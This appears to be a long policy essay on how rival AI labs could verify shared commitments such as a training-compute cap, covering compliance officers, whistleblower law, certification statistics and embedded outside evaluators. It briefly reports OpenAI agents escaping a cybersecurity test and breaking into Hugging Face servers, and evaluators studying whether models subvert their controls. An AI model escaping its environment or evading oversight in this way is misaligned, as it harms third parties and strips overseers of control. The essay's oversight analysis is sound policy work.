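The trial cannot show which of the four changes produced the result, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay but no repeat measurements, for example, auditors could take both the extra money and a bribe.

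An internal officer's situation differs from that of these auditors in several ways. The auditors could all reach the chimney, so the trial is evidence about whether people look and report honestly, not whether they can find a hidden compartment. Another engineer could check a pollution reading within days, while two experts might disagree for months about whether a training run broke a commitment. Two years is also too short to test whether friendships with plant staff would bias the auditors. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the sample, and the plants probably reduced their emissions because they feared such penalties. If breaking a shared commitment has no comparable penalty, honest reports might not make a lab behave any better.

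### Risk officers at American banks

A study of banks is closer to the situation of an internal officer, though its design is weaker. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) uses information on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management to score the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. Banks that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The pattern also held over 2000 to 2008 in an analysis that controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and compared each bank with itself over time. In a later version covering 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets afterwards.

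Strong risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. A board that becomes more cautious might both strengthen its risk officer and take fewer risks, and the officer would then get credit for the board's change of mind. The study includes statistical corrections for this, but such corrections rarely remove all doubt. A risk officer's success also depends on whether the bank avoids losses, whereas a rival lab cares whether a witness reports a breach truthfully, even if the report is expensive. The study is mainly useful here as evidence against the claim that independent officers inevitably make a company less competitive, since the banks with stronger risk functions did not earn less.

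### What each countermeasure costs

**Pay not tied to company value.** This is the countermeasure closest to what worked in Gujarat, and a lab could adopt it at once. The officer would sell any shares before starting and be paid only in cash. A lab might have to pay her a far higher salary than a colleague who also receives stock, though the sum would be small compared with its spending on chips. Recruitment is a bigger problem, because people who expect the shares to multiply in value will turn the job down. Good pay is also not enough without audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

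**Allowing only independent directors to remove the officer** would stop a chief executive from dismissing one in an afternoon. It would have helped Roseman only if MF Global's directors had been willing to defend him, and they had approved every increase he worried about. The rule is still worth having, even though a weak officer can stay for months while part-time directors gather the facts.

**Fixed terms.** A single, non-renewable term of about five years removes the officer's temptation to please whoever would decide on her reappointment. But the lab may be stuck with a mediocre officer for years, and in her last year she may start to court her next employer. A paid year away from the industry afterwards would reduce that second problem but put off some candidates. Her contract should also fix her reporting line, budget and access for the whole term, because otherwise the lab could leave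 her in office with nothing to do.

Guaranteed severance of two years' pay, whatever the stated reason for dismissal, would compensate an officer for having few other jobs to go to. It would not protect her inquiry, because a rich lab could easily afford to pay it. An independent party should hold the money from her first day, and she should not have to promise silence to receive it. A lab will want an exception for serious misconduct, which is reasonable as long as an arbitrator decides whether it applies. The drawback is that the lab would occasionally have to pay someone who deserved to be dismissed.

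**Two officers with separate reporting lines.** One officer could report to the board's safety committee and the other to an outside body, and each could repeat a random fifth of the other's inspections. If an officer falsified ten inspections, there would be about an 89% chance that her colleague repeated at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). To suppress a finding, an executive would have to silence two people who answer to different bosses. This seems the most promising addition to cash pay, because repeat checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat. However, a second officer doubles the number of people who can open every compartment, and each officer may assume that the other is watching a difficult project. Management could also quote whichever officer was milder, so both reports should go out in full, not merged. The benefit shrinks if the same influence, such as loyalty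 to the founders, can compromise both officers.

**Rotation.** There is only poor evidence that moving officers on before they make close friends is enough to prevent slow capture. Gujarat barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the old system was still corrupt because the plant chose and paid the next firm. Rotation also takes time away from the office's work. If a new officer needs a year to learn the lab's systems, learning takes up a third of the office's time with three-year terms and a fifth with five-year terms. Over ten years, an office of five would need about 17 people with the shorter terms but only ten with the longer ones, and each would leave knowing secrets from every compartment. A lab could get much of the benefit of rotation with fewer of these drawbacks by keeping officers for five years, replacing one each year, and moving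 each officer to a different group of compartments every twelve months.

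## From a finding to a statement that a rival can believe

Even if an officer has full access and a secure post, people outside the lab may never hear about a breach she finds. Suppose that in the invented compute case she matches the three teams' records and finds that the lab exceeded the cap. The rival that relied on the promise should hear of this, but the project's leaders, the company's lawyers and its directors may each have a reason to hold her finding back.

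### The path out of the company

A lab can settle the path in advance, including what the officer may do when someone blocks it.

| Step | Who can stop it | What the officer may do then |
|---|---|---|
| Written record | A manager who wants it kept oral, or a lawyer who claims it as privileged | Write it under her own authority and lodge proof of it outside the company |
| Chance to correct | A project leader who does not reply | Go ahead at the deadline and note the missing reply |
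| Board committee | A chair who keeps it off the agenda | Send it to every independent director |
| Regulator | Officials who lack the power or the interest to act | Try another authority, and tell the other labs anyway |
| Other parties to the commitment | The chief executive, or a court protecting trade secrets | Refuse to sign the next certification |

The record should identify the commitment, the location of the evidence and anything the officer could not see. It should leave out training methods, so that nobody can later withhold the whole document to protect them. The day she writes the record, the officer could send a digital fingerprint of the file to an outside body. The fingerprint would later prove that the record existed on that day and that nobody had altered it since, without revealing its contents.

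The project's leaders need a short chance to correct the facts. They might explain, for example, that the rented chips ran finished models for customers and that there was no second training stage. The officer should suspend the deletion of logs before she contacts the leaders. If the facts are confirmed, the finding goes forward even when the lab has since deleted the model, because the other labs need to know about the breach as well as the remedy.

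The board committee may attach comments but should not edit the finding. If the project has five days to reply and the committee has ten, the finding can leave the company on day 15. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

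### How legal privilege can bury a finding

A general counsel can block disclosure of a finding without telling anyone to keep quiet. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so the officer cannot waive it, even for a report she wrote herself.

A former employee of the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root alleged fraud on US government contracts in Iraq and asked for the records of the company's internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to hand them over because it had investigated to follow federal contracting rules and its own code of conduct. In 2014 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the records could be privileged as long as getting legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation. A lab's lawyers could probably make the same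 claim about an inquiry they had directed, even if a safety policy required the inquiry.

Privilege also gives careful lawyers a reason to oppose telling a rival about a finding. Showing a privileged report to someone outside the company usually waives the privilege, so people suing the lab could then demand the report.

But privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. The job log is still an ordinary business record after someone emails it to a lawyer. The officer should write her factual record before she asks for legal advice, and put any legal questions in a separate memo. The agreement between the labs should also waive privilege over findings about the commitment. A lab that claimed privilege anyway would be breaking the agreement, and the rival would learn something from the breach.

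### What California's law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but breaking a promise to a competitor is often legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a similar gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. Existing laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

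SB 53 partly closes this gap. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the invented cap. Its broadest protection is for a "covered employee", defined in the text on FindLaw as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. In effect, this makes a lab's safety staff designated witnesses, but it doesn't entitle them to enter a compartment or require them to look inside one.

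According to FindLaw, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer can belong to that last group if her job includes catastrophic risk. A lab should write that responsibility into her job description to help protect both her own reports and those her colleagues make to her.

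Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. This exclusion is clearer than Anthropic's provision for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

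The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters when the employer gives another reason for the dismissal, as in a case that Sayidali and colleagues recount. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it.

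A breach of a shared commitment may still fall outside the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A training run 20% over an agreed cap would not obviously pose such a risk. But the law also requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that any employee may report noncompliance to the authorities. If a lab writes a commitment it shares with a rival into this framework, breaking that commitment would probably violate state law.

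A lab that adopts a cap has to put it in the right document. Anthropic says in its RSP that it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so adding a cap to the RSP alone might not be enough.

Enforcement is weak. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. An employee can also sue for damages or ask a court to block her dismissal, which is probably the greater deterrent. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course.

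The report would not reach a rival either. The text published by Counsel Stack allows California officials to pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Sidley's copy of the bill exempts such reports from the state's public records law, so a competitor could not use that law to obtain one.

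### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly concerns safety frameworks and incident reports. An officer there may get more help from the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as covering contractors and reports of danger to the public. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to SB 53 but may not protect the same people. A lab with staff in several states would do better to write the strongest protection into all their contracts.

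In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers may go straight to a public authority, which normally has three months to give feedback. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training. If the lab in the invented case had recorded only the 6 × 10²⁶ operations on its own machines, the officer could report the false figure, even though EU law contains no such cap. She might struggle to claim this protection if she worked in California for an American company.

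Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

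Other federal proposals focus on audits. A draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, possibly including some or all of SB 53. A narrower House bill followed in July (Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their plans for AI are unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

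### Why compliance staff rarely get whistleblower awards

The SEC pays people who report violations of securities law 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the sanctions exceed $1 million and the person supplied original information. A broken safety promise could qualify if the lab misled investors about it. But under SEC Rule 21F-4, information generally does not count as original if it comes from someone whose main duties are compliance or internal audit. Employers already pay these people to find violations, and the SEC did not want to reward them for bypassing the internal process they run.

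The rule has three exceptions:

- The officer reasonably believes that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or its investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or her supervisor, or since she learned of the violation in circumstances suggesting that they already knew.

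In August 2014 the SEC announced an award of more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties. The employee had reported a violation internally and went to the SEC after the company did nothing for 120 days. If an officer at an AI lab told the audit committee about a forbidden training run on March 1, the 120 days would end on June 29, and the run could be over by then.

The rule limits only the award, so an officer may report to the SEC on the first day. She may need to do so to be protected from retaliation, because in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the awards, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An officer who waits 120 days to qualify for an award lacks that protection in the meantime, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects some internal reports at listed companies.

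### Three ways to tell a rival

None of these laws gives an officer a right to report a finding to a competing lab. The labs have to create that right in their agreement, which they could do in several ways.

| Method | What the rival receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic certification | A signed statement, for example every quarter, that the lab kept the commitment | The officer may sign out of habit, and a breach can go unreported until the next date |
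| Exception report | A notice only when the officer finds a breach | Silence could mean compliance, a missed breach or a silenced officer |
| Right to put questions | Answers to specific questions | The rival has to know what to ask, and may fish for secrets |

An advantage of certification is that a missing signature is visible. An executive can hide a breach under exception reporting by stopping one letter, but under certification he needs someone to sign a false statement. A court might forbid the officer from disclosing a trade secret, but it is unlikely to order her to sign a statement she believes is untrue.

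A rival can use questions to learn what a standard form misses. In the compute case, a rival could ask whether any model trained that quarter had used machines outside the lab's own cluster. A truthful yes would lead to the invoice. The best arrangement is probably a quarterly certification, an exception report within days of a confirmed breach, and about three questions a quarter. A neutral body could remove questions about model designs.

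What a rival can conclude also depends on the wording, so the certification should list any compartment the officer did not enter, quote the commitment exactly and report any change to it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. If a lab can revise its policy in this way, its officer could truthfully certify compliance with a much weaker promise than the one readers remember.

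### How far a clean certification should reassure a rival

A rival might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that the other lab broke the commitment. Out of 100 labs in that position, 20 would have broken it. If compliance offices catch half of breaches, 10 of the guilty labs get no certification. The other 10 get one, as do all 80 innocent labs, so 10 of the 90 certified labs are guilty, or about 11%. If the offices catch nine in ten breaches, only 2 of 82 certified labs are guilty, or about 2.4%.

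If *p* is the chance of a breach beforehand and *c* is the share of breaches that lead the officer to withhold certification, the chance of a breach after the officer certifies the lab is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]. This assumes that officers never withhold certification from an innocent lab.

| Chance of a breach beforehand | After a clean certification, if the office catches 50% | If it catches 90% |
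|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% |

The rate at which offices wrongly accuse innocent labs has little effect on how far a rival can trust a clean certification, but it matters a good deal for an accusation. Suppose 20 of 100 labs are guilty, and offices catch 90% of breaches but also accuse 5% of innocent labs. Then 2 of the 78 certified labs are guilty, about 2.6%. But 4 of the 22 accused labs are innocent, so a rival that abandoned the commitment after every accusation would be wrong nearly one time in five. This is another reason to give the project a chance to correct the facts.

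*c* has to reflect honest reporting as well as detection. If an office detects 90% of breaches but executives suppress a third of its findings, only 60% of breaches lead to a missing certification. The chance of a breach despite a certification is then about 9%, nearly four times what it would be if executives suppressed nothing.

Seeded tests, in which breaches are planted for a compliance officer to find, can help a rival estimate how often the officer would detect a real one. Even if the officer finds all 20 planted breaches, the true miss rate could still be 14%. At that rate, there would still be a 3.4% chance of a breach after the officer reports finding none, or more if someone had hidden it well.

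Repeated clean certifications may add less assurance than they seem to. If the office had an independent 50% chance of finding the same breach each quarter, a second clean certification would cut the chance that a breach exists from 11% to about 6%. But if the evidence is in a compartment missing from the register, the office will miss it every quarter.

### Making the officer's word worth more

A rival cannot watch the officer search, and it knows that her lab chose her and pays her. It may therefore assume that *c* is low, however good she is. Penalties for false certification, a say in her appointment and an outside review of her work would each give the rival a reason to raise its estimate of *c*.

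Penalties are hard to make large enough to deter a company. Suppose a lab expects to gain $500 million from a false certification and sees a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion ($500 million / 0.2) to remove the expected profit. SB 53's $1 million limit is far below that, and even $1 million a day for a year would total only $365 million. Personal penalties for a knowingly false signature should work better, because the officer would gain much less from the lie than her employer. The labs could agree to financial penalties by contract, but criminal penalties would need a law.

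Publishing the certification could bring in a regulator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish labs for breaking their promises in the White House accord of September 2026, because they made those promises publicly. The same reasoning could apply to a public certification, but probably not to one sent privately to a competitor. The accord specifies no sanctions, so nobody yet knows how strong this threat is.

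Requiring both labs to approve the officer would reduce the suspicion that one had picked someone friendly. They could list five qualified people, strike two names each, and appoint whoever remained. Neither lab should then be able to remove her alone. But if the same list serves both labs, each may strike the candidates it expects to be toughest on its own staff. Separate lists would avoid this.

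An outside reviewer can test the officer's work without repeating all of it. Anthropic's annual third-party review of procedural compliance is a possible starting point, but a rival currently learns little from it because Anthropic does not commit in its RSP to publishing the result. The company's public log of policy updates up to May 26, 2026 doesn't mention a published review. GovAI judges that Anthropic's Risk Reports and safety roadmaps are valuable but still rely largely on self-reporting.

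A procedural review would be more useful to a rival if it also checked the officer's certification against her entry log and her results in seeded tests, and repeated a sample of her inspections. AIWI also wants labs to track how many internal reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often reporting leads to retaliation. A reviewer could publish these figures alongside the certification. If nearly all reports are anonymous, for example, staff may not trust the process.

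The accord's outside auditors could do this work, but each company chooses its own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the document sets no single testing method. Two labs with a shared commitment should hire the same reviewer and agree on one method, because otherwise a clean result at one lab may mean much less than at the other.

### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

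Appendix A of Anthropic's RSP shows where certifications could change a lab's behaviour. It covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
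- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If it has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

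The second commitment is demanding because it depends on every relevant competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic thinks each has an independent 20% chance of falling short, the chance that all four have adequate safeguards is only about 41% (0.8⁴). Clean certifications from all four compliance offices would raise that to about 62% if the offices catch half of failures, and to about 91% if they catch 90%. The RSP doesn't define "strong evidence" as a number, but it is hard to see how 41% or 62% could qualify, so whether the commitment ever takes effect might depend on having good witnesses at all four labs.

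This gives competitors a reason to exaggerate. If all of them claimed strong safeguards and Anthropic believed them, it might delay its own models to catch up. A certification is therefore safest when it covers specific facts, such as whether a lab ran a required test before release, and leaves Anthropic to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Trade secrets and antitrust law

An officer who calls a rival on her own initiative would take a serious legal risk. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect them for telling a competitor. Her lab should therefore authorise the certification and the exception report in writing, in advance, and limit both to what the rival needs. It can be enough at first to report that the lab exceeded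 the cap, without giving the size or design of the model.

Antitrust law restricts both what labs agree to and what they tell each other. Courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and a joint cap on training could look like such an agreement. Exchanging details of costs, computing capacity or release dates can also be illegal if it helps competitors coordinate. Officers could more safely send the details to a neutral body, which would tell the labs only whether each had kept the commitment.

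According to Business Standard, companies in the White House accord will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from antitrust law. Before they start, labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop a state attorney general or a private company from suing, so labs that wanted firm protection would need an exemption from Congress.

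## Outside evaluators with employee-level access

A lab can also let in people it does not employ. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened well before any release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Such a test would also come too late for a forbidden training run, which is over before there is a finished model to test.

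Some evaluators have already seen more than the finished model. For a review published in October 2025, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and an internal critique of that report, and interviewed key employees. But METR was assessing Anthropic's own argument, largely with evidence that Anthropic supplied. An embedded evaluator should be able to look for evidence inside the company directly.

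### From a pledge to signed agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic promised the evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match it. Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

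On September 22, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could use, but harder to justify for a broken promise, since the other lab may be holding back its own models in the meantime.

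The companies and the evaluators then argued about who would control publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers called in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

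Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

The terms of these arrangements differ a great deal. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes Anthropic's arrangements with METR and with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. At OpenAI, the outside groups are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research published its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of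 all four projects.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with access roughly like that of the company's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
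| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report | A narrow subject | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models and periods; staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
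| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second project is still open | Its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
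| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Work aimed mainly at helping OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which gives METR staff company hardware and office space, comes closest to the September pledges. Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. But it can ask for more access during the project, and it will report publicly what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Every evaluator should copy this clause, which is roughly an outsider's equivalent of a compliance officer's log of refusals.

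The restriction on internal models is more serious, because a model trained in violation of a cap would probably stay inside the company for some time. Transluce could describe the problem to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full findings, but it could not tell the public or a rival lab.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

1. Evaluators make narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
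2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the tier below.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR in the highest. Starting a new evaluator on a small project is reasonable, since neither side yet knows how the other works, but an evaluator who hopes for promotion to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio is writing about Anthropic while Anthropic decides how far to trust it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and letting someone outside management decide whether an evaluator has met them.

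The planned work with Faculty raises a different concern, because a harsh report could cost Faculty's parent company sales. The parent, the consulting firm Accenture, sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models under a partnership that the two companies announced in December 2025. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and Faculty would probably fail that test if it also covered a parent company's business. Faculty may still be good at technical testing, where others can repeat the work, but it would be a poor choice for assuring a competitor that Anthropic had kept its word.

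Goodfire has a milder version of the problem. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A rival lab would want to know whether OpenAI could make another such offer.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that labs give it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could survive without any lab's money, but it needs the labs' permission to do this kind of work.

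### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it works worst for the most important testimony. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a training run continued on rented machines. Apollo would need the invoice or the job log to prove it. If those records fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm an accusation against itself.

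UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees who can start such a conversation, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. For now, an employee could not safely take a worry to Apollo in confidence.

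### Does employee-level access reach every compartment?

When a lab divides information among its staff, "employee-level" access depends on which employee is meant. Anthropic compares METR's access to that of its risk assessment teams, who probably see more than most of their colleagues. METR would still miss whatever those teams miss. Reuters' account of the agreement includes neither a list of compartments nor a right to enter those closed to the risk teams.

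METR's three exclusions all have good reasons behind them, and all three could matter in the invented compute case.

- **Model architecture.** For many models, the number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 20% over the cap. Someone who knew both figures could therefore suspect a breach without ever seeing the invoice. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR could not do this calculation.
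- **Legally privileged material.** If the general counsel takes over an inquiry into the run, METR cannot read the resulting report. It could still read the officer's separate factual record.
- **Customer data.** The project's leaders might claim that the rented chips served customers. METR could test that claim against usage records, but Anthropic might classify some of those as customer data.

The evaluators at OpenAI would have even less chance of finding the breach. METR's project there covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The invented cap counts every phase, so METR could know everything about that run and still not know the total. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. A project leader might casually mention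 there that a job had moved to other machines.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about how much Apollo could see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and its transcripts and monitors, had contact with staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

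That omission makes it hard to judge who is right. Nightingale argues in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo has at least kept the right to explain publicly what limited its work. If Apollo does report that it could not reach a conclusion, readers should treat that as a gap in the evidence rather than as reassurance. A published list of requests, like the one Transluce has promised, would settle much of the argument.

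### Whether evaluators check the lab's promises

None of the four projects at OpenAI tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. They mostly study how models behave. METR may well discover that a model deceives its users, for example, but it hasn't been asked to find out whether OpenAI trained a larger model than the company had promised. The closest thing to a check on OpenAI's own conduct may come in 2027, when Transluce plans to study how the company uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

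METR has more freedom to publish at Anthropic, which cannot veto its findings on the company's practices. METR could presumably publish evidence of a broken commitment if it came across any, but that freedom does not oblige it to look for any. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, published in October and November, concern misaligned models and automated research.

A small change in scope would help. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by a developer. Two labs could write a shared commitment as such a claim, for instance that neither trained any model with more than 10²⁷ operations between January and March. The evaluators would then know which records they needed, and a lab that refused to provide its cluster's logs would be refusing to support that particular claim. A vague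 commitment, such as a promise to maintain adequate safeguards, would be harder to turn into a useful claim.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on what employees are willing to tell them. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Outside evaluators were still negotiating their access at the time.

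Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers wrote in their open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

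OpenAI repeated that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns did not influence its decision. It also cited a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI did not identify the information or who received it in the statement, which is reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

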